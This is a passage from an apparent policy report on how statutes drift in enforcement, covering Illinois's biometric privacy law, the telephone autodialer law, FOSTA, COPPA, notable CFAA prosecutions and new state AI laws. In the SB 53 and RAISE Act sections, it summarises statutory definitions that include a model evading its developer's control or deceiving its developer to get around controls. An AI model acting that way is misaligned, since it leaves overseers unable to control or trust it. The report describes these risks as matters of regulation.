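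A worker who scans a finger twice a shift for 250 shifts a year makes 2,500 scans in five years, which would be worth $2.5 million at the lower rate of $1,000 a scan and $12.5 million at the higher rate of $5,000. Five years is the time limit for suing, which the Illinois Supreme Court had set in another case two weeks before it decided Cothron's. White Castle estimated that a class of up to 9,500 current and former workers could claim more than $17 billion, Insurance Journal (2023) reported. That is about $1.8 million each, or some 1,800 scans at $1,000. If each worker could claim for only one violation, the same class could claim $9.5 million at the lower rate.

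In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), four of the seven Illinois Supreme Court justices counted each scan of a fingerprint as a separate violation of the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), because a company can "collect" or "capture" the same fingerprint more than once. They also said that damages under the act are discretionary, so a court can award less. Taft's *Illinois Supreme Court Calls Upon the Legislature To Fix BIPA* explains that the majority thought concerns about ruinous awards were "best addressed by the legislature" and asked it to make its intent clear. In a dissent reproduced by the Washington Legal Foundation (2023), Justice David Overstreet argued that legislators had never meant to "impose extraordinary damages on businesses".

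In 2022 a jury found that the railway company BNSF had violated the act 45,600 times, once for each truck driver in the class, which came to $228 million at $5,000 per violation. After *Cothron* the judge threw out the award because damages were discretionary, and BNSF settled for $75 million. But a company facing a claim for billions had good reason to settle before it learned how lenient its judge would be.

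In 2024 the Illinois General Assembly amended the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act to limit repeat claims. A company that repeatedly takes the same fingerprint from the same person by the same method now commits one violation, and that person can recover at most once. The legislature also allowed electronic signatures on releases, but it did not change the right to sue or the damages of $1,000 and $5,000.

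The number of suits fell by 65 percent the next year. Some of the drop was probably due to timing, because lawyers had rushed to file between the legislature's vote and the governor's signature, according to Beecher Local's *IL biometrics privacy reforms apply to past cases, too* (2026). In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit applied the limit to cases already pending, as Bloomberg Government's *Illinois' Biometric Privacy Law Amendment Deemed Retroactive* (2026) reports. Illinois state courts don't have to follow that ruling.

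Duane Morris thinks the lawyers moved to more lucrative statutes, possibly including the Video Privacy Protection Act. Congress passed that law in 1988 after a newspaper published a Supreme Court nominee's video rentals. It allows $2,500 in damages, and plaintiffs now use it largely against tracking software on websites. Riley counted more than 250 class actions under it in 2024, up from 137 the year before.

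### Did the biometric law drift?

Legal Newsline, which belongs to the US Chamber of Commerce's campaign against excessive litigation, reports that the overwhelming majority of suits under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) were against employers. Federal complaints look more evenly split. Of 13 filed in the first quarter of 2024, six were about employment, four of them over fingerprint time clocks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal BIPA Complaints in Q1 Drop to Four-Year Low* (2024). But most plaintiffs sued in state court, so the federal figures do not refute Legal Newsline. Bloomberg Government's *Employees Fought for Biometric Privacy From AI in 2023* (2024) counts only 81 federal complaints in 2023, against Duane Morris's total of 417.

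The legislature had considered employers, however. Link's bill defined a release as informed written consent, and the version that passed added "a release executed by an employee as a condition of employment". A fingerprint stolen from a time clock is also as hard to replace as one stolen from a checkout. The ACLU and other privacy groups filed a brief supporting Rosenbach, and their co-counsel called the decision "a clear win for consumer privacy" on Public Citizen's blog. The ACLU also sued Clearview AI under the act for building a facial recognition database from billions of online photos. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop selling access to the database to most private businesses in the United States.

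This evidence suggests that the conduct the law covered drifted only a little from what legislators intended, but the size of the penalties drifted much more. Legislators were worried about a company losing millions of irreplaceable fingerprints, while plaintiffs claimed billions of dollars over missing forms.

Newer suits move further from the original concern by targeting software that may not identify anyone. In 2024 one judge allowed a suit over a cosmetics company's virtual make-up tool to proceed. Another dismissed a claim over software that the social network X uses to screen photos for nudity, because the plaintiff had not plausibly alleged that the software scanned face geometry.

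### Which machines are autodialers?

Congress passed the Telephone Consumer Protection Act in 1991 to protect people's privacy from telemarketing, as JD Supra explains. Some dialling machines at the time called numbers at random or in sequence, so they reached emergency lines and could tie up every phone in an office. The act bans most calls made to mobile phones with an "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialer, unless the recipient consents. It defines an autodialer as equipment that can "store or produce" numbers to call, "using a random or sequential number generator", and dial them.

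Recipients can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly or wilfully. Senator Ernest Hollings, the bill's sponsor, hoped they would sue in small claims courts without a lawyer. But the act doesn't cap total damages, which made it better suited to class actions. A company that sends one unlawful text to a million people could owe $500 million.

Businesses later stopped dialling at random and called people from lists. In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission decided that some equipment that dials from lists could be an autodialer under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA). In 2018 the Ninth Circuit held that a device needed only to store numbers and dial them automatically to qualify (Crowell & Moring, *Supreme Court Limits the TCPA's Definition of Autodialer*, 2021). WebRecon, a company that tracks consumer lawsuits, counted a few hundred suits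 under the act in 2010 and nearly 5,000 in 2016.

Some suits were far from what Hollings had in mind. A Los Angeles Lakers fan texted the team hoping to see his message on the scoreboard, then sued over the automatic reply. A Pennsylvania woman bought at least 35 mobile phones so that she could sue over the calls they received. Both lost their cases. These two cases do not show what share of the suits were opportunistic, and many plaintiffs sued over calls that almost anyone would find a nuisance.

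Noah Duguid received several texts warning that someone was trying to get into his Facebook account, though he alleged that he had never used Facebook, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Declines To Extend Telephone Consumer Protection Act's Coverage* (2021). Facebook sent such warnings automatically to numbers that users had given it.

In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Facebook, holding that an autodialer must be able to use a random or sequential number generator (Romoser 2021, *Court says Facebook did not violate anti-spam law*). Justice Sonia Sotomayor applied the phrase about the generator to both verbs in the definition, "store" and "produce". She added that under Duguid's reading, the definition would cover virtually every modern mobile phone (Courthouse News).

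The ruling limited the ban to the kind of machine that troubled Congress in 1991, which few companies still use. A business can now text a long list of strangers without using an autodialer. The ruling brought enforcement closer to Congress's concern about those machines, but moved it away from Congress's concern about the unwanted calls themselves.

*Supreme Court Sides with Facebook and Limits Federal Robocall Ban* (Levenson, 2021) predicted a significant drop in class actions. Filings fell at first. WebRecon's total went from more than 3,000 suits in 2020 to fewer than 2,000 in 2021, a much steeper fall than in the years since the 2016 peak. But plaintiffs turned to parts of the Telephone Consumer Protection Act that do not mention autodialers, such as the ban on prerecorded voices and the rules protecting numbers on the national do-not-call list. By 2024 class actions were rising again.

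### A crime that prosecutors seldom charged

In 2018 Congress passed the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA). The law made it a crime to run a website with intent to "promote or facilitate" prostitution. The maximum sentence is 25 years if the operator promotes the prostitution of five or more people or recklessly disregards the fact that their conduct contributed to sex trafficking. Victims of this aggravated offence can sue for damages. The law also removed some of websites' immunity for what their users post. Supporters said it would help law enforcement pursue websites used for commercial sex, while critics predicted that it would fail to achieve its aim and would harm sex workers, according to Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021).

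Congress asked its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to check on the results. GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021) found that in almost three years, prosecutors had charged the aggravated offence once, against the owner of cityxguide.com. They had charged the basic offence in one earlier case, and the judge acquitted the defendant on that count. One person had sued, seeking $26 million in damages, and a court dismissed the suit.

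Justice Department officials told GAO that prosecutors had rarely used FOSTA because it was new, and the Constitution forbids punishing people for conduct that was legal at the time. They also said prosecutors had succeeded with older racketeering and money laundering laws. GAO found at least 11 federal cases against operators of commercial sex websites between 2014 and 2020, most of which relied on those older laws. The authorities had seized Backpage, the largest such site, five days before FOSTA took effect.

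This makes FOSTA an odd example of under-enforcement, because prosecutors were pursuing the conduct but had little need for the new crime. Officials told GAO that the new charge could still be useful because it carried longer sentences and could serve as a backup if another charge failed. Stuntz's theory would predict both uses. Gretta Goodwin, who was responsible for the GAO report, told Filter that three years might be too soon to say the law was of little use.

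Website owners responded to FOSTA before prosecutions began. Craigslist closed its personal ads in March 2018, after Congress passed the bill but before the president signed it and before the seizure of Backpage. Other operators moved their servers and domain names abroad, mainly to Europe. GAO could not separate FOSTA's effect on these operators from the effect of the seizure, because the two came so close together. Buyers and sellers of commercial sex spread out across smaller sites, review boards, "sugar dating" services and social media.

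This made investigations harder. Backpage had generally answered legal requests, while evidence from overseas sites could take months or years to obtain. According to a 2019 FBI document, the bureau's ability to find victims and traffickers dropped significantly after the Backpage seizure.

The phrase "promote or facilitate" was broad enough to give lawful websites reason to be cautious too, since a forum where sex workers share safety advice might seem to facilitate prostitution. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., read those words to cover only aiding and abetting prostitution when it upheld the law in 2023, five years after Craigslist took down its personal ads.

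### A law that stayed on target

Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) in 1998, after the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) surveyed 212 children's websites and found that 89 percent collected personal information from children and that fewer than 10 percent gave parents any control over it. The act requires a parent's consent before a site collects personal information from children under 13. It applies to sites directed to children and to other sites that actually know a user is under 13. The FTC and state attorneys general can enforce it, but parents cannot sue under it.

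The FTC's main cases fit this purpose. In 2019 YouTube paid $170 million over tracking viewers on children's channels, after promoting its popularity with children to toy companies. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, agreed in 2022 to pay $275 million. Amazon paid $25 million in 2023 over children's voice recordings and other data from its Alexa assistant. Even a case near the limit of the law's scope, against the review site Yelp in 2014, concerned children whose data the company collected when they registered on its app.

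Congress also gave the FTC the power to write rules under COPPA, which helped the law keep up with new technology. In 2013, after taking public comments, the agency extended its definition of personal information to location data, photographs and the identifiers that advertisers use to track people. By contrast, employers and prosecutors who wanted the CFAA to cover something new had to persuade a judge that its existing wording already covered it.

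The FTC brought only about 30 cases in COPPA's first two decades. In 2018, Irwin Reyes and colleagues published automated tests of 5,855 popular free children's Android apps and found that a majority were potentially violating the act. General websites also have a reason not to ask users' ages, because they must comply only if they actually know that a child is using them. COPPA has kept its aim but has been somewhat under-enforced.

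### Who sues, for how much, and over which words

| Law | Who may sue | What they can get | Key term | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois biometric law | Anyone whose rights under it a company infringed | $1,000 or $5,000, multiplied by scans until 2024 | "Each violation" was ambiguous | Thousands of suits, mostly against employers |
| Telephone law | Recipients of calls, and governments | $500 to $1,500 a call | "Autodialer" had a technical but ambiguous definition | Thousands of suits, then a narrower definition |
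| FOSTA | Federal prosecutors, and victims of the aggravated offence | Prison terms, or proven damages | "Promote or facilitate" was broad and undefined | Few cases, but websites closed or moved |
| COPPA | The FTC and state attorneys general | Penalties paid to the government | "Directed to children" was loose, but FTC rules explained it | About 30 FTC cases in 20 years, on target |

A private right of action did not produce a wave of suits by itself. FOSTA has one, but a victim must prove both the damage and an aggravated crime by a website operator, who may be abroad. The biometric and telephone laws require much less proof and provide a fixed sum, which a lawyer can multiply by the number of people in a class. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, found that lawyers' fees in biometric class actions averaged $11.5 million, Legal Newsline reports.

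Enforcement can drift without fixed damages, however. The CFAA doesn't provide them, but civil suits under it multiplied because employers had their own reasons to sue former staff. RICO offered triple damages instead.

The amount people can recover seems to affect how many suits they bring more than a law's wording does. The clearest evidence comes from two cases in which a legislature or court changed one feature of a law and left the others alone. When Illinois reduced what each person could recover but kept the right to sue, suits fell by 65 percent. When the Supreme Court narrowed the definition of an autodialer but left the $500 damages in place, plaintiffs sued under other parts of the telephone act. These are only two cases, and the rush to file in Illinois exaggerates the drop there.

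Vague wording seems to matter in other ways. Of the four laws, FOSTA had the broadest key term and the fewest cases, though that breadth may have frightened lawful websites. Under the biometric and telephone laws, lawyers already had a reason to sue, and ambiguity affected how much each case was worth and which companies were at risk. COPPA's key term was also vague, but the agency that interpreted it had no financial stake in the penalties.

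When enforcement is left to governments, though, they may do little. Governments have brought few cases under COPPA, and New York City has made little use of its 2021 law on hiring algorithms.

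## How do prosecutors and regulators choose their first cases?

When a government office brings only a few cases under a law, each one matters more, and the first often matters most. The judge who hears it may decide what the law's words mean for later defendants. Businesses use it to judge whom the office will pursue next. It can also show other lawyers which claims work, as the ruling for Alexander Rosenbach did under the Illinois biometric law.

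### What makes a good opening case

An office testing a new law wants to win, so it looks for simple facts, strong proof and a victim whom jurors will pity. A well-known defendant is also attractive, because news coverage warns everyone else without further work by the office. But well-known defendants tend to have good lawyers, which can make the case harder to win.

Staff time is also short, and a company that has already collected its evidence saves investigators months of work. In 1990 a Senate committee said law enforcement had "sometimes been reluctant" to pursue computer crime. Sgarro (2020), in *Debugging the CFAA's Hybrid Structure*, traces the private right of action in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to this lack of official attention. Congress expected private suits to deter hackers at little cost to the government.

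Careers and elections also influence which cases prosecutors choose. Richard Boylan (2005) found that US attorneys, who run the federal prosecutors' offices, went on to better jobs when their offices had won longer prison sentences, while conviction rates made no clear difference. Siddhartha Bandyopadhyay and Bryan McCannon (2014) found that elected prosecutors in North Carolina took more cases to jury trial when they were under pressure to win re-election, and that the average sentence from those trials fell. This suggests that they were trying weaker or less serious cases to be seen in court.

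Both studies are about ordinary crime, and neither looked at how an office picks its first case under a new statute. But an elected attorney general who sues companies has similar reasons to want attention. A suit to protect children attracts more attention than one over missing paperwork, and several early state suits against AI companies, including Kentucky's, are about children.

### Why court cases are a poor sample of disputes

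Most disputes never reach a judge, and those that do are unusual. George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained why in a 1984 article, *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*. Suppose a landowner claims $10,000 under the drone law and a trial would cost each side $2,000. If both sides think the landowner has a 90 percent chance of winning, the landowner expects to gain $7,000 from a trial after costs, and the pilot expects to lose $11,000. Any payment between those figures leaves both better off, so they settle. But if the landowner puts the chance at 70 percent and the pilot puts it at 20 percent, the landowner expects to gain $5,000 and the pilot expects to lose only $4,000. They go to court because the pilot won't offer as much as the landowner would accept.

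Disagreements this wide are most likely in close cases. If judges generally rule against pilots who fly below 30 metres, pilots will settle disputes about drones at 5 metres, and landowners will drop disputes about drones at 100. The trials will mostly be about drones at around 30 metres, and landowners will win roughly half of them. If judges moved the line to 60 metres, the trials would mostly be about drones at around 60 metres, and landowners would still win roughly half. The trials are therefore poor evidence of how high drones usually fly.

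The prediction that each side wins about half the time depends on both having the same amount at stake. A company that expects hundreds of similar claims has more to lose from a bad precedent, so it may settle the cases it would lose and fight the rest. Prosecutors filter cases further, because they can drop a weak one before anyone outside the office hears of it.

This makes drift hard to judge from published opinions. A hacker who steals passwords often pleads guilty because the law is clear, while a salesman who copies a customer list has an argument worth taking to an appeals court. Someone who read only appellate opinions would conclude that the CFAA was used almost entirely against employees. Mayer avoided part of this problem by reading complaints and charges instead of opinions.

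### Two early hackers

The CFAA's first defendant closely matched the offender Congress had in mind. Phillip Fadriquela, a data processor, broke into federal computer systems at night. "I was just playing," he told reporters, according to Mayer. Prosecutors indicted him in 1985 and charged nobody else under the 1984 act. Sgarro attributes the lack of other cases to the act's narrow wording.

Robert Morris was also an intruder. In 1988, as a first-year graduate student at Cornell, he wrote a self-copying program, or worm, to expose weak security on computer networks. He released it from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to hide where it came from. It got into other machines by exploiting bugs in two common programs, using connections that let users of one computer into another without a password, and guessing passwords.

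Morris programmed the worm to skip any computer that reported already having a copy. He worried that administrators would make their computers falsely report a copy, so he had the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. The worm checked computers far more often than he expected, and computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000. A judge sentenced Morris to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

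Morris argued on appeal that the government had to prove he intended the damage. A House committee had described the offence as "malicious damage", which gave his argument some support. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that the government only had to prove he intended the access. The court pointed out that the 1984 act had required a guilty state of mind for both the access and the damage, while the 1986 version required it only for the access.

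Morris also argued that he was not an outsider, since he had accounts at Cornell and other universities on the network. The judges replied that Congress had meant to cover someone who has lawful access to one computer and uses it to break into another. The Senate's example was a Labor Department employee who uses the department's machines to enter an FBI computer.

The prosecution fit the law's purpose, but it produced a broader rule than the House committee's phrase had suggested. After *Morris*, an intruder could commit a felony by causing damage he had tried to avoid. An uncontroversial defendant can help prosecutors because judges may be more willing to read a law broadly when the defendant has plainly broken in.

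### The MySpace hoax

In Lori Drew's case, prosecutors had a defendant before they had a suitable law. Drew lived in O'Fallon, Missouri. According to the indictment, she and others created a MySpace profile in 2006 for a fictitious 16-year-old boy. They used it to flirt with Megan Meier, a 13-year-old former classmate of Drew's daughter, and then to reject her cruelly. Megan killed herself the same day.

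Missouri prosecutors did not charge Drew. Federal prosecutors in Los Angeles then began to look at fraud statutes, reasoning that they had jurisdiction because MySpace was based in Beverly Hills, according to anonymous sources in a *Los Angeles Times* report quoted by the Digital Media Law Project. They indicted her in May 2008 for conspiracy and three felonies under the CFAA. They argued that the false profile broke MySpace's terms of service, which made her access unauthorized, and that she had used that access to inflict emotional distress.

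The jury acquitted Drew of the felonies, could not agree on the conspiracy charge, and convicted her of three misdemeanours, which required only the unauthorized access. Judge George Wu overturned these convictions in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Decision on Defendant's F.R.Crim.P. 29(c) Motion* (2009) because the government's theory made the act unconstitutionally vague. He reasoned that ordinary people do not expect a breach of contract to be a crime, and that under this theory a website's owner would decide what was criminal. He objected mainly that the theory gave prosecutors no guidelines for choosing among millions of offenders.

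MySpace had about 400 million profiles and could not tell how many broke its rules. People could join without opening the page that contained the terms. A parent who messaged neighbours to sell a daughter's Girl Scout cookies would have broken those terms. Megan also broke them, because she was younger than the minimum age of 14.

Wu wrote in his footnotes that he had found nothing in the legislative history to suggest that Congress foresaw using the act against cyberbullying. He also noted that MySpace had not complained to the authorities, and that nearly all the decisions treating a breach of a website's terms as unauthorized access came from civil suits. That last point supports the idea that prosecutors borrowed their theory from private plaintiffs.

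Drew's case had a sympathetic victim and wide publicity, which make a prosecution attractive even when the law fits badly. Wu ruled against the prosecutors, but the following year the Eleventh Circuit accepted a theory much like theirs in *Rodriguez*.

### The prosecution of Aaron Swartz

Aaron Swartz was a well-known programmer and activist who had argued for free access to scholarly work. From the autumn of 2010 he used MIT's network to download about 4.8 million articles from JSTOR, a digital library of academic journals, or about 80 percent of its journal database. *Report to the President* (Abelson, Diamond and colleagues, 2013) reviewed MIT's part in what followed. MIT's lawyers said the university had cut off his access several times and that he had got around the blocks. Staff later found his laptop in a wiring closet.

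In July 2011 a federal grand jury indicted Swartz on four felony counts, one for wire fraud and three under the CFAA. A second indictment, in September 2012, had 13 counts, mostly because it split the same conduct into separate events. The theoretical maximum prison sentence rose from 35 years to 95, although Abelson and colleagues note that federal sentencing guidelines give little weight to the number of counts. They estimate that he realistically faced about seven years if convicted at trial.

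The prosecutors offered much shorter sentences. Their office recalled first offering to recommend three months, while Swartz's lawyer at the time recalled 13 months, and later offers were for six months or less. Every offer required him to plead guilty to a felony, and none guaranteed that he would avoid jail. This is the kind of bargaining that Stuntz described. Swartz refused, and died by suicide in January 2013, before his trial.

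Unlike in Drew's case, the evidence against Swartz included efforts to get past technical blocks. The second indictment dropped the claim that he had exceeded his authorized access and kept the claim that he had no authorization. But MIT staff said investigators never asked whether Swartz himself, rather than his laptop, was allowed on the network. In 1994, when the same prosecutors' office was investigating an MIT student, David LaMacchia, MIT told the office that his use of its network was not unauthorized, and the office charged him with a different offense.

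Swartz settled with JSTOR in June 2011, returning the data and paying $26,500, most of it for legal fees. JSTOR's lawyers then told prosecutors that JSTOR would prefer no charges, while MIT stayed neutral.

The lead prosecutor, Stephen Heymann, explained his reasons to MIT's outside lawyer in August 2012, according to the lawyer's memo of the call. He said the government had to consider deterring others as well as the views of the immediate victims. He also complained that the office had let Swartz come to the courthouse instead of having him arrested, and that Swartz had used the time to start a "wild Internet campaign". In his view, this had moved the case from a human level to an "institutional" one. The only campaigning Abelson and colleagues could identify was a statement and petition by Demand Progress, a group Swartz had helped found. If the memo is accurate, public support for the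 defendant made the office less willing to compromise.

The four cases seem to show prosecutors growing bolder, partly because Congress broadened the law after 1984. Prosecutors could not have charged Drew or Swartz under the narrow 1984 act, and Congress created the offence charged in Drew's case in 1996. Drew and Swartz are also famous because their cases were so disputed, and neither resembled the most common kind of defendant in Mayer's data.

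### An arrest after a hackers' conference

One of the first criminal cases under section 1201 began with a complaint from a large company. Dmitry Sklyarov, a 27-year-old Russian programmer, wrote part of the Advanced eBook Processor, which his Moscow employer, ElcomSoft, sold online. The program removed the encryption from electronic books in Adobe's format so readers could copy or print them. Sklyarov later told the court he had developed it as a practical application of his dissertation research.

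Adobe took its concerns to the FBI in late June 2001, according to Computerworld's *Russian arrested for alleged DMCA violations*. On 7 July an FBI agent swore out a criminal complaint accusing Sklyarov of violating the ban on copy tools (O'Connell, *Affidavit for Complaint*, 2001). The maximum penalty was five years in prison and a $500,000 fine. Sklyarov then travelled to Las Vegas to speak about weak e-book security at Def Con, a hackers' conference. FBI agents arrested him on 16 July, and a court held him without bail.

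The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *U.S. v. ElcomSoft & Sklyarov Archive* records the reaction. The Association of American Publishers encouraged the prosecution. Ross Anderson, a cryptographer at Cambridge University, wrote to the US attorney, Robert Mueller, about the alarm among academics abroad. Activists planned a protest against Adobe for 23 July, and others called for a boycott of its software. That day Adobe withdrew its support for the complaint and joined the Electronic Frontier Foundation in recommending Sklyarov's release.

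Prosecutors carried on without Adobe, and in August a grand jury indicted Sklyarov and his employer, ElcomSoft, on five counts each. In December the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California agreed to let Sklyarov go home and to dismiss the charges against him later if he testified truthfully and broke no laws in the meantime. That left ElcomSoft as the only defendant facing trial.

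ElcomSoft failed to get the charges dismissed on constitutional grounds, but a jury acquitted it of all of them in December 2002, as Bowman reported in *ElcomSoft verdict* (2002). Nobody disputed that the company had sold software for breaking Adobe's locks. The jury had to decide whether it had wilfully broken American law. The foreman said afterwards that jurors had also struggled with the idea that e-book buyers had no rights over their e-books.

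Representative Rick Boucher called the prosecution a "travesty" and said that Congress had never meant the act for people like Sklyarov. Before the law passed, Boucher had doubted the need to ban devices, so his view is weak evidence of what the majority intended. ElcomSoft was charging money for a program whose only use, by Sklyarov's own account, was to make unprotected copies of electronic documents, which is very close to the conduct the act bans. The case looked like an abuse because prosecutors chose to charge a visiting researcher, whom agents arrested after a talk.

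Prosecutors continued their cases against Swartz and Sklyarov after the organizations whose property was at issue had lost interest, and they prosecuted Drew without any complaint from MySpace. A private plaintiff can drop a suit as soon as it becomes embarrassing. But a company whose complaint helped start a criminal case may not be able to end the case by withdrawing the complaint.

### Do first cases predict later ones?

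The first CFAA cases were about break-ins, but the law did not stay limited to them. About half of the criminal defendants in Mayer's data had allegedly got around a technical barrier. The first cases were also no guide to civil suits, which Congress did not allow until nine years after Fadriquela's indictment.

The early cases under Section 1201 followed a similar pattern. The suit over DeCSS and the ElcomSoft trial were both about locks on films and books, as Congress expected. Within weeks of the ElcomSoft verdict, though, Lexmark tried to use the section to protect its trade in spare parts. *ElcomSoft gets off* (2002) predicted more criminal trials, but company lawyers started many of the disputes that later drew criticism.

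A first case that fits the law's purpose is weak evidence that later cases will fit it too. Prosecutors who want to win will open with a clear case even if the law's wording could cover much else. A first case far from the law's purpose would be stronger evidence of how the law will be used, because the office must have either passed over clearer cases or failed to find any. None of the laws discussed here began with such a case, so this second idea is untested.

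Early private suits that succeeded were a better guide to later cases. The self-storage company's suit of 2000 resembled the typical later civil case under the CFAA. The ruling for Rosenbach came before the peak in suits under the Illinois biometric law. It predicted the legal argument in those suits better than it predicted who would be sued, since Rosenbach was a customer and most later plaintiffs were workers. Hindsight makes these examples look clearer than they were, because people forget the early suits that other lawyers ignored.

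## What do the AI laws say, and who can enforce them?

The AI laws of 2023 to 2026 are too new to have produced many cases, but their wording shows who can enforce them and how much an enforcer could win. Most American laws leave enforcement to state attorneys general. California's laws on companion chatbots, programs that can act as a friend or partner, also let injured users sue. The laws on the most capable models mostly require companies to publish and report information, and the penalties are small compared with those companies' revenue.

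### California's law on frontier models

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its predecessor, SB 1047, would have made developers take safety precautions before training a model, hire independent auditors and pay penalties if the model did serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024 because, he said, it regulated models by size regardless of how people used them. He then asked a group of experts for recommendations, and SB 53 follows their emphasis on disclosure.

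In the findings of California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), legislators expressed concern about "catastrophic risks from both malicious uses and malfunctions", such as AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. They also declared an intent "to create more transparency". A suit against a company that hid dangerous test results would fit these aims, but a suit over a biased hiring tool would not.

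A frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, counting later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains one, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

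- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. All frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model. They may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

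Frontier developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as death or injury caused by losing control of a model or by someone stealing or tampering with its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

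Only the attorney general can recover the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company liable to pay it. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident breaks the law but does not owe this penalty. Employees who manage these risks can sue if their employer retaliates against them for reporting a danger. The act does not give people harmed by a model any new right to sue.

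Much of this restraint was deliberate. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the changes that sponsors made to answer opponents. The sponsors cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and limited most kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm. They also removed the attorney general's power to change, through regulation, which developers the act covers. Instead, the Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations to the legislature. In an earlier analysis by the committee, incident reports went to the attorney general, but under the final act they go to the emergency office.

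These changes give an attorney general less room to widen the law, but they also make under-enforcement more likely, because the office that can sue is not the first to receive the incident reports. Business groups wanted further limits and complained that a company might pay $1 million for a paperwork error. They asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, but legislators did not add the grace period.

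A large developer that breaks its own framework violates SB 53. Under the contract theory of the CFAA, a computer's owner could also write rules with legal force, but those rules exposed other people to prosecution. A developer's framework binds only the developer, which gives it a reason to promise little. An attorney general may find it easier to punish a company for breaking detailed promises than vague ones.

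California's unfair competition law may offer another way to enforce SB 53. It covers any "unlawful" business practice, so plaintiffs can use it to sue over violations of other statutes. Local prosecutors can seek penalties under it, and private parties who lost money or property can seek an injunction and get back what the business took from them. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's own penalty, but a separate clause preserves remedies under existing law. A plaintiff could argue that this clause leaves the unfair competition law available. A company would answer that legislators chose a single enforcer on purpose. If judges sided with the plaintiff, local prosecutors and private parties could enforce the act, though the committee's analysis mentions neither.

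### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, was originally stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law, according to Davis Polk. The amended findings in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) closely follow California's, including the mention of wildfire forecasting. The two laws also have nearly identical definitions of a frontier model, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident.

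The remaining differences could matter in a lawsuit. California requires a framework that describes how a developer "approaches" each subject, while New York requires one that describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. New York also gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. The 72 hours can start once a developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, even if it isn't certain.

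A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the RAISE Act and can write rules under it, and the attorney general can sue, but private parties cannot. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the department and share the cost of administering that requirement, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. This is closer to the arrangement for children's online privacy, where the FTC's rules helped the law keep up with new technology, though the department's experience is in supervising banks and insurers. JD Supra reports that the bill that first passed set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and that the governor's office announced limits of $1 million and $3 million.

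Illinois enacted a similar law in July 2026. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). Its main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the audit (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties concerning frameworks and audits start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

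An audit could reduce under-enforcement, since the attorney general can ask for a report that an outsider has already prepared. It could also shift attention towards whatever auditors find easy to check, such as whether a document exists. Under two California laws of September 2026, the state will designate independent verification organizations and register AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out AI audits needed to comply with state law, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports.

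### Companion chatbots and private suits

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. Customer service bots and some video game characters are exempt. Operators must have a protocol for responding to talk of suicide, and must tell users they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person could be misled. If operators know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and must take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images.

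Anyone who suffers an "injury in fact" from a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The Illinois biometric law also set a fixed sum per violation without saying how to count violations. If an operator never sends the break reminders and a 15-year-old has a session of more than three hours on each of 200 days, a court could find one violation, worth $1,000, or 200 violations, worth $200,000. For a class of 10,000 similar teenagers, the total would be $10 million or $2 billion.

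Unlike Alexander Rosenbach in Illinois, plaintiffs under SB 243 must show that the violation caused them an injury. A missed reminder might not injure anyone. Lawyers will probably argue that lost sleep, distress or subscription fees count as injuries, and the law's reach depends heavily on whether judges agree.

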